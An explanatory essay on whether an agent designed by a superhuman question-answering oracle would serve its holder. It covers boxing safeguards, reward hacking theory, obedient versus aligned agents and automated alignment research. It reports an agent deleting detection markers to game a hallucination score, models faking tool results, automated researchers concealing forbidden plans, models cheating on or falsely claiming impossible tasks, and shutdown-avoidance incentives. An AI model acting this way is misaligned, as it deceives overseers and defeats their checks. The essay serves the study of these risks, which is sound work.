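# Would an autonomous agent designed by a superhuman oracle serve the person who asked for it?

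## What an oracle is and what it hands over when asked for an agent

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It has no robot arms or bank account and can't send instructions to other machines, so it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. The oracles that worry researchers are hypothetical and far more capable than any human in every field. An oracle's holder is the person or organisation that controls it and asks it questions.

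A holder often wants something done, and an answer does nothing by itself. But the holder can ask the oracle how to build a second AI, one that acts, and then build it. This breaks no rule, since the oracle has only answered a question. Yet an autonomous machine is now acting in the world, designed by a system that the holder cannot match in any subject. Would that machine do what the holder meant? If the holder can't understand the design, how would they find out?

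The word "oracle" has other uses. In computability theory, a branch of mathematics, it means an imaginary black box that solves any problem of one class in a single step. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) also applies the word to components that a larger system queries for one kind of task. Its main example is the computer algebra system, software that solves equations and integrals symbolically. A pocket calculator is an oracle in this narrow sense. It is better than any human at arithmetic, but nobody fears it and it can't design an autonomous agent, because arithmetic is all it can do.

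### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the oracle with two other types of AI in his book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. Grace points out that even an AI with an ordinary office job and no plans to take over the world would count as a sovereign. She suggests that the types differ in how far a system acts on a set of preferences and in how much say humans continue to have in what it does. Humans have far more say over an oracle than over a sovereign, since nothing follows from an oracle's answer until a person acts on it.

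Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, instead treats the oracle as a subtype of genie that accepts only one sort of command. This classification matters little, because on Grace's summary each type can more or less emulate the others, and they differ mainly in the safety measures a holder can apply. For example, a holder can seal an oracle in a room and still get its answers, which would not work for a sovereign that has to run a railway.

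### Why anyone would settle for answers

The case for the restriction starts from the premise that a superintelligent system would be much better at reaching its goals than humans are, so a flaw in those goals could be disastrous, and nobody knows how to write down goals without flaws. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all then at the University of Oxford, is the best-known study of the oracle as a way around this problem. It observes that making a superintelligence safe in general has turned out considerably harder than people expected, and it examines the narrower case of an oracle.

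Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, environmentalists and neo-Nazis each built an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would all differ. If they each wanted a safe oracle, they would all ask for a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong compares the two tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Human values take a great deal of description, so a safe autonomous AI should be many orders of magnitude harder to specify than a safe oracle. He cautions against taking this measure too literally, and no one can compute it, but the informal argument holds up well enough. It also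 implies that if the oracle's holder wants an agent, the values that the oracle could do without must still be specified somehow, because the agent needs them.

The safeguards that the three authors examined, which Armstrong's companion paper and Sarma and Hay both summarise in part, include four that matter most here:

- No means of acting. The hardware sits in a sealed enclosure, perhaps a Faraday cage (a metal shell that blocks radio signals), with no manipulators and little or no control over anything that moves. Armstrong prefers dumb barriers to clever ones: an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock through a blinking light, but it could not kick down a wall without limbs.
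- Narrow questions. The holder asks for things that a yes or a no can settle, and avoids open-ended requests.
- Limited output. If the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "undetermined", each answer carries less than 1.6 bits of information, and an oracle that wanted to talk its holder into something would need a long time to do it. Allowing a probability to three significant figures raises that to roughly ten bits. It also raises the risk, though the holder then needs fewer follow-up questions.
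- A reset after each answer. The oracle starts every question from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, which makes it hard to carry a plan across a series of answers.

Each of these makes the oracle less useful. Arbital's extreme example is a system that can safely report that a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. People might be able to build it, but they do not see how to save the world with it. Whoever holds an oracle is therefore tempted to ask broader questions and accept longer answers.

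None of the authors thinks that a box is enough. Armstrong cites role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and argued by text with a human gatekeeper, who stood to gain ten dollars by keeping him in. Yudkowsky got out in three of five games. Five games between humans are thin evidence about a superintelligence, but they show that a gatekeeper with an incentive to refuse can still be persuaded. Armstrong also worries that an oracle could hand over brilliant technology containing a "poison pill" that nobody can detect. Whether an oracle would want to do this depends on whether it has aims at all, which is a separate question. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

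### Asking for an agent

Conversion means getting autonomous action from an oracle by asking it to design an agent and then building that agent. The design is whatever the oracle hands over, and the designed agent is the system the holder builds from it, which acts in the world without anyone approving each step. A holder who attempts this has already relaxed some of the safeguards, because a yes-or-no answer can't contain a design.

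The proposal's supporters have considered using an oracle to create an agent. Sarma and Hay report, as one of the attractions of oracles, that an oracle could help researchers design autonomous superintelligent agents safely. It might explain the theory of safe agents until human researchers understood it well enough to design the agent themselves, or it might simply give them the design. The second route is much quicker but leaves the researchers knowing about as much as they did before.

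There is also a respectable argument for taking the design and doing the building oneself. According to Grace's summary, a holder that would heavily confine a genie anyway might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. People can inspect a blueprint before acting on it, though how much this helps depends on whether they can understand it.

Suppose an electricity company that runs a regional grid has an oracle. The company decides each hour which power stations run, matches supply to demand every second, keeps spare generating capacity in case something fails, and chooses when to shut down lines for repair. It asks the oracle for an agent to run the grid "at the lowest cost without blackouts". The oracle returns a design that none of the company's engineers can understand, even after weeks of study.

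### What the engineers can read

"Cannot follow it" covers several situations, because a design can come in three forms.

It can be a finished program: source code that computes the agent's decisions by explicit steps, as ordinary software does. The engineers can read every line. With luck they can also find the place where the program states what it is trying to achieve. For the grid this might be a quantity that the program tries to make as small as possible,

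cost + λ × unserved energy,

where "unserved energy" is the electricity that customers wanted and did not get, and λ is a price that the program attaches to each unit of it. A large λ makes blackouts very unattractive. What the engineers may be unable to do is see how ten million lines of code lead from that formula to the decision to shut a particular line on a particular Tuesday, or whether the variable with the name "cost" really measures what the company calls cost. They understand each step and lose the whole.

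The oracle can hand over a trained model. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, and a neural network is in practice a short program plus a very large file of numbers, the weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs scored well. Engineers can read the program and print any weight. But a weight of 0.0173 carries no label, and the network's knowledge and its goals, if it has goals, are spread over billions of such numbers. No line contains a description of the model's purpose. Researchers have tools that recover part of what a network represents, but what they recover falls short of explaining why it acts as it does.

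The design can also be a training recipe, which specifies the structure of the network, the data or simulated grid to train it on, the rule that scores its behaviour, and the training schedule. In some ways this is the easiest of the three kinds of design to understand. The scoring rule could be the formula above with a minus sign in front, which every engineer at the company would understand. The company also runs the training itself, so it can stop the process, look at half-trained versions and change things. But the agent does not exist yet when the company receives the recipe, and the engineers may have no idea why the recipe contains the steps it does. Training then produces a model as opaque as any other trained model. The formula also has a different role from the one it had in the program, where the agent calculated with it. Here the formula only scores the agent during training,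 and the agent may learn to pursue something else that earns good scores.

Actual designs may well mix these forms, as present-day AI agents generally do. In these agents, an unreadable trained model sits inside a readable, ordinary program that feeds it information and carries out its commands.

Armstrong noticed a trade-off in giving an oracle safe motives, and it applies equally to an agent. Training a system to behave safely by reward and penalty is much easier than writing a utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a score) that would make it safe. But people can verify that a system follows a formula in front of them far more easily than they can check the "messy incomprehensible result" of training. A superhuman oracle might not find it hard to write an explicit program, so the company could perhaps insist on one, but a readable program for running a grid might still be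 too long for a human to understand.

### Aligned with the holder

An agent is aligned with the holder if it is trying to do what the holder intends. This definition is narrower than "safe" or "good", and people easily confuse it with several other things.

An agent might obey only the letter of a request. For example, a power company might ask for an agent that saves fuel without causing blackouts. The agent could do this by lowering the voltage across the region every evening until lamps dim and motors strain. The company would be appalled, because it meant for customers to have a normal supply.

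Serving the holder's interests is different from being aligned with the holder. Suppose the managers intend to put off replacing old transformers to meet this year's budget, and this is a mistake that will cost them dearly in ten years. An aligned agent can tell them so, but it puts off the replacement if they stick to their decision. An agent that quietly ordered the transformers might help the company, but it would still be pursuing its own idea of what is good for the company.

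An agent aligned with the oracle's holder may still be bad for other people. If the company intends to run its cheapest and dirtiest station all summer beside a town, the aligned agent runs it. The same problem arises on a larger scale among the quarrelling groups Armstrong lists, since an autonomous AI that one group regards as safe may horrify the others. Knowing whether an agent would be aligned with the holder does not settle the serious question of who should hold an oracle.

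The word "trying" also matters, because an agent can be aligned and still fail. If it does its best to keep the lights on but fails in an ice storm because its forecast was wrong, it is aligned but not good enough at its job. A more worrying agent could run the grid well for years for reasons unrelated to what the company wants, and stop doing what the company wants only when circumstances change. The company's board, engineers and lawyers may also intend somewhat different things. A workable definition of the company's intent is whatever the people entitled to decide would still endorse once they understood what the agent was doing and why. That test is fair in principle, but these engineers can't apply it because they don't understand the agent well enough.

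A mismatch between the agent's goals and the company's can come from four sources. The first is the request, the only one the company writes itself. The words "at the lowest cost without blackouts" may leave out things the company cares about, and an agent built exactly to order would then pursue the wrong thing. Second, the oracle may have its own aims and write them into the design. Third, the oracle's traits may pass to the agent unintentionally, for instance when the recipe uses the oracle's outputs as training data. Fourth, training can teach the agent a goal other than the one the scoring rule was meant to teach, even when the request was sound and the oracle honest. A program with an explicit objective and no learned parts avoids the fourth danger, while a training recipe is open to all four.

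## What the holder can ask for: a stated goal, an obedient agent or an aligned one

The electricity company's words, "at the lowest cost without blackouts", are only one way to ask for a grid agent. The company could write its goal as a formula and ask for an agent that pursues the formula, but then it has to get everything right beforehand. It could instead ask for an obedient agent, which does what the engineers tell it, including stopping, but then the company has to keep giving good instructions. Or it could ask for an aligned agent, which wants what the company wants, and leave the whole problem to the oracle, including working out what the company wants.

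### A stated goal

A proxy is a measurable goal that stands in for the intended one. The company intends its customers to have electricity whenever they want it, but no program can calculate that directly, so the formula must use something the company records. Suppose it uses the control room's log of energy lost to blackouts. An old rule excludes power cuts scheduled for maintenance from that log. The rule did no harm while people ran the grid, because repairs are necessary and customers get a warning.

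The agent tries to minimize cost + λ × unserved energy, where λ is $10,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). It compares two plans for the coming week. The honest plan pays for plenty of spare generating capacity. The relabelling plan omits most of that capacity, cuts power much more often, and records nearly all of the cuts as maintenance.

| Plan | Running cost | Energy customers go without | Energy logged as blackouts | Score from the log | Score from what happened |
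|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $5.0m | 20 MWh | 20 MWh | $5.2m | $5.2m |
| Relabelling | $4.6m | 300 MWh | 10 MWh | $4.7m | $7.6m |

The agent sees only the log, so it chooses the relabelling plan. Raising the penalty for blackouts, an engineer's natural response, makes things worse because the penalty applies to logged blackouts and the relabelling plan has fewer of those. With λ at $100,000, the honest plan has a scored cost of $7.0m and the relabelling plan $5.6m, so the relabelling plan's lead grows from $0.5m to $1.4m.

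The company can change the logging rule. The agent might then pay customers to sign contracts under which a power cut counts as a voluntary saving, and the company would have to close that loophole too. Is there any proxy short of the true goal that an agent can't exploit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this question for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy collects on average. Two reward functions, with totals J₁ and J₂, are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

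J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

π′ scores higher under one reward function, and π scores higher under the other. The two grid plans are such a pair once their scores are negated, since the company wants low scores. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and an agent that improves on the proxy can never get worse on the true goal.

Their small example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (1 point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 points), which are worth 2 points to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. Roughly, an owner can leave things out without making the proxy hackable as long as their combined value is no more than the value of any single thing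 left in.

But the proxy is safe only while the robot is limited to the eight simple policies, in which it either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide what to do. The proxy gives half a point on average to a robot that cleans the attic on heads and otherwise does nothing, and no points to one that always cleans the kitchen. The owner prefers the clean kitchen, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

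Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. A policy's total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

where R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s,a) is how often the policy does so on average, with later occasions counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and each reward function is a constant slope across that space. If two slopes point in even slightly different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other. The exceptions are a slope that is completely flat, which makes the reward function useless, and two slopes that point the same way, in which case the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. So over any set of policies with room for a small step in every direction, an unhackable proxy is either useless or equivalent to the true goal.

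The set of all policies meets this condition. So do the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so ruling out bad or erratic policies doesn't help. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in their frequencies, every true goal has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. The company would still have to find that proxy. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A real grid fits these assumptions only approximately.

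Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only plans it ranks wrongly are ones the agent would never come across. A robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would give no credit for doing so. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising hand-made proxies caused hacking in five of nine settings. These are fair reasons for the company not to worry much about a weak agent, but they are less reassuring about an agent that a superhuman oracle designed to search for good plans, because that agent will come across many more plans.

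*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more lenient definition. The proxy must track the true goal reasonably well under some existing way of behaving, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the true result is worse than under that existing behaviour. If the honest plan is what the company's own staff do now, the relabelling plan counts as hacking even under this definition. Guarantees are easier to get under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising the corrected reward functions its method produces can't lead to worse results than the existing behaviour. The company would welcome such a guarantee, but it presumably consulted an oracle because it hoped to do better than its present staff.

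### An AI that redesigned agents to raise a score

AI systems already design agents to meet a stated goal, although nobody has a superhuman oracle. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own code. A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads, writes and runs software. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Practical systems can't produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues used test scores instead.

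The process began with one simple agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed an improvement and edited its own code to make it. The system tested the new version and kept it in the archive if it could still edit code. The language model never changed, so all the improvement came from the ordinary program around it.

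After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of what the agents learned was generally useful, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. That agent had gained sensible new features, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best one.

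Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different goal. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its results. For example, it might write that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the program add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the tool use was made up. The highest possible score was 2.0.

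One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem somewhat. Another reached 2.0 after two changes to its code. It had removed the lines that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to detect, but the original fault remained. The result closely resembles the relabelling plan, and anyone choosing between the two agents by score would have wrongly picked the second.

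This is a single documented case, and the researchers scored each agent on only three problems, so it doesn't show how often such gaming happens. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and report that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. The grid company can't hide its formula from an oracle it has asked to build an agent for that formula. The researchers could also see what had happened by reading a short change to an ordinary program. The same trick would be much harder to find in ten million lines of code or in the weights of a trained model.

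Later systems have changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole lineage of agents. This measure is still a proxy for the ability to improve, though it may be a better one.

### An obedient agent

The company could avoid writing a formula by asking for an obedient agent, whose only goal is to do what its holder tells it. A corrigible agent accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by its holder, but need not carry out other orders. A really obedient agent should also be corrigible, because an order to stop is an order like any other.

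*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues for this target. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) The essay describes an agent that does what its holder means and checks before doing anything with large consequences. It compares the agent to a good employee who, when told to sell more of one product, won't do it by taking sales from another, because the boss might not want that. The employee also won't clear the boss's diary for a month because the boss seems to need a holiday, even if the boss does need one. An agent like this would ask the company before it started lowering the voltage every evening.

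The main attraction of an obedient agent is that nobody has to write down human values first. The holder can decide what it wants as it goes along. Armstrong's argument for oracles also applies to some extent, since groups with opposed values could all order the same obedient machine and give it different instructions. The design would need a method for finding out what the holder means, but that method is probably much shorter to describe than everything the holder values.

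Partial success is also worth more with an obedient agent than with a formula. If the agent follows instructions even fairly well, the company can tell it to be honest, ask how it would interpret various commands, and retrain it if the answers are alarming. The essay argues that a holder can make a roughly obedient agent more reliable this way. This depends on the agent already being willing to answer truthfully, and the essay admits that asking questions won't help if the agent is deceptive at its core.

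The obvious objection to an obedient agent is that it may follow the words of an instruction and miss its intent. Today's language models are less prone to this than the genies of folklore, but an agent can also understand an instruction perfectly and take obedience too far. In the essay's examples, an agent might kill its holder after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt the work, seize power so that it could carry out any later command, or manipulate the holder into giving commands that are easy to follow. The goal also conflicts with itself, because an agent that wants to follow future instructions has a reason to avoid being switched off, after which it can't follow any.

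Checking with the holder helps, but it takes time. The company matches supply to demand every second, and engineers can't approve decisions that fast, so they would have to give broad instructions and let the agent fill in the rest. The broader the instructions, the more the agent has to rely on its own idea of what the company wants, and the less asking for an obedient agent differs from asking for an aligned one.

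An obedient agent also carries out instructions that its holder will regret, such as the managers' decision about the old transformers. The agent can warn the holder first, and the essay predicts that holders will become wiser as they take advice from increasingly capable agents. But a warning only helps managers who can follow the reasoning or will trust it. The essay's greater concern is holders whose instructions everyone else will regret, since an obedient agent gives its power to whoever commands it.

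The objection most relevant to conversion concerns how quickly ability grows. The essay relies on months or years passing between roughly human and superhuman AI, so that the holder can question and repair the agent while mistakes are still survivable. It says that a quick change might make the approach too risky to use. A company that builds an agent from an oracle's design could skip the gradual period and have a superhuman agent on the first day. It could ask for a weak agent first and stronger ones later, but it would have to check after each upgrade whether the agent was still obedient. The essay warns that switching to a new architecture creates an opportunity for deception.

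The company could ask for an agent that cares about its customers instead of one that obeys. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that such an agent would still have a reason to guard against being switched off. He considers an agent that has the correct goal of increasing a population's welfare and doubts neither the goal nor its own competence. It won't kill anyone, because that would defeat the goal. But the people who can switch it off remain a threat to the goal, and it can reduce that threat without harming the population, for example by influencing those people or making itself indispensable.

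Suppose that twelve people can shut down a grid agent that serves three million. If the agent adds up welfare person by person, those twelve account for 0.0004% of the total. Clark assumes that the harm stays with the people captured and that the agent sees no value in correction. On those assumptions, capturing the twelve is worthwhile if it secures more than 0.0004% of the goal. The calculation shows that the agent has an incentive, but not that it will act on it, and Clark accepts that people dispute how often AI systems hold their goals in this settled way. He also notes two ways to avoid the incentive. An agent that is unsure of its goal can prefer to defer to people, because it can learn about the goal from their decision to stop it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also proposed agents that don't rank some outcomes against others, and Clark's calculation doesn't apply to them.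 Either way, the company has to ask for an agent that it can switch off, rather than assume that an agent with good intentions will allow it.

### An aligned agent, with the details left to the oracle

The third request, for an aligned agent, is the most ambitious and the easiest to write. The company asks for an agent that does what the company would want, and leaves the oracle to work out the rest.

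In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined someone asking an oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He argued that any oracle that can answer this question must be "FAI-complete". FAI stands for Friendly AI, his name for an AI that shares the full range of human values. The term is modelled on "AI-complete", which describes problems so hard that solving one would require solving the whole of AI.

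The argument is that the oracle can return the right code only if it understands "the right thing" as the person asking does, and uses that meaning to pick its answer from an enormous number of programs that would do something else. So its builders must already have put human values into it somehow. But they settled for an oracle because that was difficult. Yudkowsky complains that clever proposals of this kind hide the original problem in their second step.

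This is a good argument against treating the oracle as a shortcut, but a weaker argument that the company won't get its agent, since an oracle that really contained the solution could provide it. The company also wants only a grid agent that does what one company means, which is much less to ask for than an AI that always does the right thing.

The company could reduce its request further, to the simplest aligned design that people can check, even if the oracle could design a far better agent. But if human values take as long to describe as Armstrong argued, no short design can contain them. A short design could contain a procedure for learning them, but the company would then have to check what the procedure had learned. A mathematical proof might reduce how much of the design people have to read, but it would also require an exact statement of what the agent should do.

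Yudkowsky wrote long before today's language models, and his point about meaning is weaker now. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually understand what people mean. The essay on instruction-following puts the rate at over 90% without citing a source, but the general point is hard to dispute. A current model would very likely know that a company that wants fewer blackouts doesn't want the same blackouts under another name, and a superhuman oracle would surely know it.

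However, knowing what people mean is different from pursuing it. A confidence trickster understands very well what the victim wants. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, puts the distinction into symbols. Let i(s) be how well a state of the world s matches what the designers intend, u(s) the score that the agent actually tries to raise, and i′(s) the agent's own estimate of the designers' intentions. Garcia points out that worries about deceptive agents take for granted that

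Σ |i(s) − i′(s)| < Σ |i(s) − u(s)|.

That is, the agent's picture of what its designers want is more accurate than the goal they gave it. The agent needs an accurate picture to deceive them, because it has to know what they would like to see. So i′ can be accurate even when u is terrible. The coding agent removed the markers even though it had been told to leave them alone.

Garcia also proposes a way to make an agent act on i′. The designers hide part of the agent's goal from it and penalise it for learning the hidden part. People correct an agent when it misbehaves, and corrections reveal something about the hidden goal, so the agent does best by behaving as its designers would like. Garcia offers no experiments and thinks AI can't yet support them. He also acknowledges that the agent might find it easier to change what its designers want.

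The oracle's ability to explain what the company meant does not guarantee that the oracle will use that understanding when it writes the design, or that the agent the company builds will pursue what the company meant. The company needs both.

### AI systems that already do alignment research

Leaving alignment to an oracle is an extreme version of using AI for alignment research, which AI companies have begun to do. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, imagines that AI systems will eventually do all of this work. They would think of new ideas, criticise them, run the experiments and interpret the results. He regards this as the most important use of AI for making AI safe. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he classifies the ways it could fail.

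Much depends on whether people can evaluate the results. They can judge the research directly or judge the process that produced it, for instance by studying how the AI behaves in general. Experimental research is easier to judge than conceptual research, where there may be no experiment or formal method to correct a mistake. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is more promising to automate experimental work first, and that its results could make conceptual work safer to automate.

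The holder also faces a milder version of the circular problem Yudkowsky describes. In a passage in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Yudkowsky writes that AI systems capable of helping much with safety could also disempower humanity, so people would already need "substantive amounts of alignment" to use them safely. They would not need a full solution. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model about as good at alignment research as humans are, which he calls a "much easier" task than aligning a system far more intelligent than people. But an oracle's holder has skipped this stage, because the system doing the research is already superhuman.

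The most direct evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, which tried to correct bad behaviour in small language models. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
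- giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and obeying instructions hidden in documents;
- power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking.

Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, wrote each one up before seeing any results, and spent about half an hour training the model. They shared their findings and continued for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

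For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of about 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. The geometric mean therefore makes it harder to get a good score by exploiting one proxy. In a separate comparison, methods developed against a single test failed to generalise.

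The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on tests they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, also spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

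Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The humans had to submit an idea without testing and improving it, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The experiment shows that an AI can search through many methods quickly when each attempt gets a reliable score, but not that it has better judgment than an experienced researcher.

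The automated researchers also cheated at times. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the researcher resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the tests in its training data or concealed a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a final result. Chen and colleagues caution that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued its score harder might tamper with the evaluation itself.

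Success here may not carry over to an oracle's agent, because the process works only when there is something to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures have no test, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The grid company could test whether its agent lies under pressure, but it has no similar test for what the agent would do if it had a chance, five years from now, to make itself impossible to replace.

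Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why AI research on such questions could mislead people even if the AI is not trying to deceive them. Some tasks, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the world, have no clear standard of success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. If people train an AI on their own approval of its research, the mistakes that survive will be the ones people are worst at noticing. Other mistakes may go unnoticed because no human researcher would make them.

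They also describe how sound research can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that its agent has a hidden goal, and the oracle supplies ten studies that each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. In most sciences, later failures would expose the mistake, but a powerful agent's first failure might be a catastrophe.

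Impossible requests may be the most dangerous kind. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no solution, and that GPT-5.5 claimed in 29% of cases to have finished such a task. If nobody can build an aligned grid agent to the company's requirements, the company needs to be told so. It might instead receive a finished design and a convincing report. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they had no standard test for deciding whether an AI is ready to do this kind of research.

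## Whether the oracle has aims of its own to build into the design

Suppose the company's request is sound and the oracle understands it perfectly. The company could still get the wrong agent if the oracle wants something else and uses the design to get it. This fear rests on four claims:

1. The oracle has preferences about what happens in the world.
2. An agent working outside the box could further those preferences.
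3. The oracle can shape the design for this purpose without the company noticing.
4. The oracle can make the agent pursue the oracle's goals.

If all four are true, the company should expect an agent that serves the oracle. If any of them is false, this argument fails, though the agent may still be bad for other reasons.

### Whether finding answers requires goals

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". A superhuman oracle has to choose what information to gather, which methods to try, and which of an enormous number of replies to give. People overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, yet they had to want to answer, buy the watch and learn as a baby to turn their head. Yudkowsky doesn't insist on the word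 "goal", but he argues that something must push the oracle very hard towards good answers.

He is probably right about that, but the first claim requires more. A route planner searches hard for the fastest way to the airport and has no preference about whether anyone drives there. An oracle could likewise search for a good grid design without caring what happens to the grid.

An oracle could acquire a stake in the world by wanting to be right. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that an AI can make questions about the world easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world. For example, an oracle that wants to forecast electricity demand accurately could study the customers more closely, or it could design a grid agent that gives every household the same fixed ration each hour, which would make demand very easy to forecast. The oracle would design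 such an agent only if it cared about its future forecasts as well as its current one.

An oracle could also acquire a stake by accident, because one that can plan already has most of what an agent needs. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* responds to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion of building AI as a tool instead of an agent, and argues that the two would be much more alike inside than outside. Both need a model that predicts the world and have to find their user within it. An oracle that can design a good grid agent must also work out which actions lead to which results. If training happened to give it a preference about those results, it would already know how to act on that preference. This is a reason to worry that the first claim is true, but it doesn't show that it is.

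### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

Some researchers have tried to design oracles with no stake in what people do with their answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-seeking oracle would give that answer. Their "counterfactual oracle" has no reason to. If the company wanted a forecast of next Tuesday's peak demand, the procedure would be:

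1. The company asks for the peak in megawatts, which a machine can measure on the day.
2. The oracle gives its answer. With some small probability, say 1 in 100, an "erasure" then occurs, which means that nobody will ever see the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the company switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then reads the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits until Tuesday, compares the answer with the actual peak, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

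The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual peak, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the oracle its best average score when it states the value it really expects. One example is −(F − o)². Suppose the oracle thinks that peaks of 900 and 1,100 megawatts are equally likely. If it answers 1,000, it loses 10,000 points either way. If it answers 900, it loses nothing half the time and 40,000 points the other half, which is 20,000 on average.

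The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It therefore earns nothing by persuading an engineer to open the box, and does best by being accurate.

The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Forecasts that people saw were partly self-fulfilling. The company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company due to make 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when people did.

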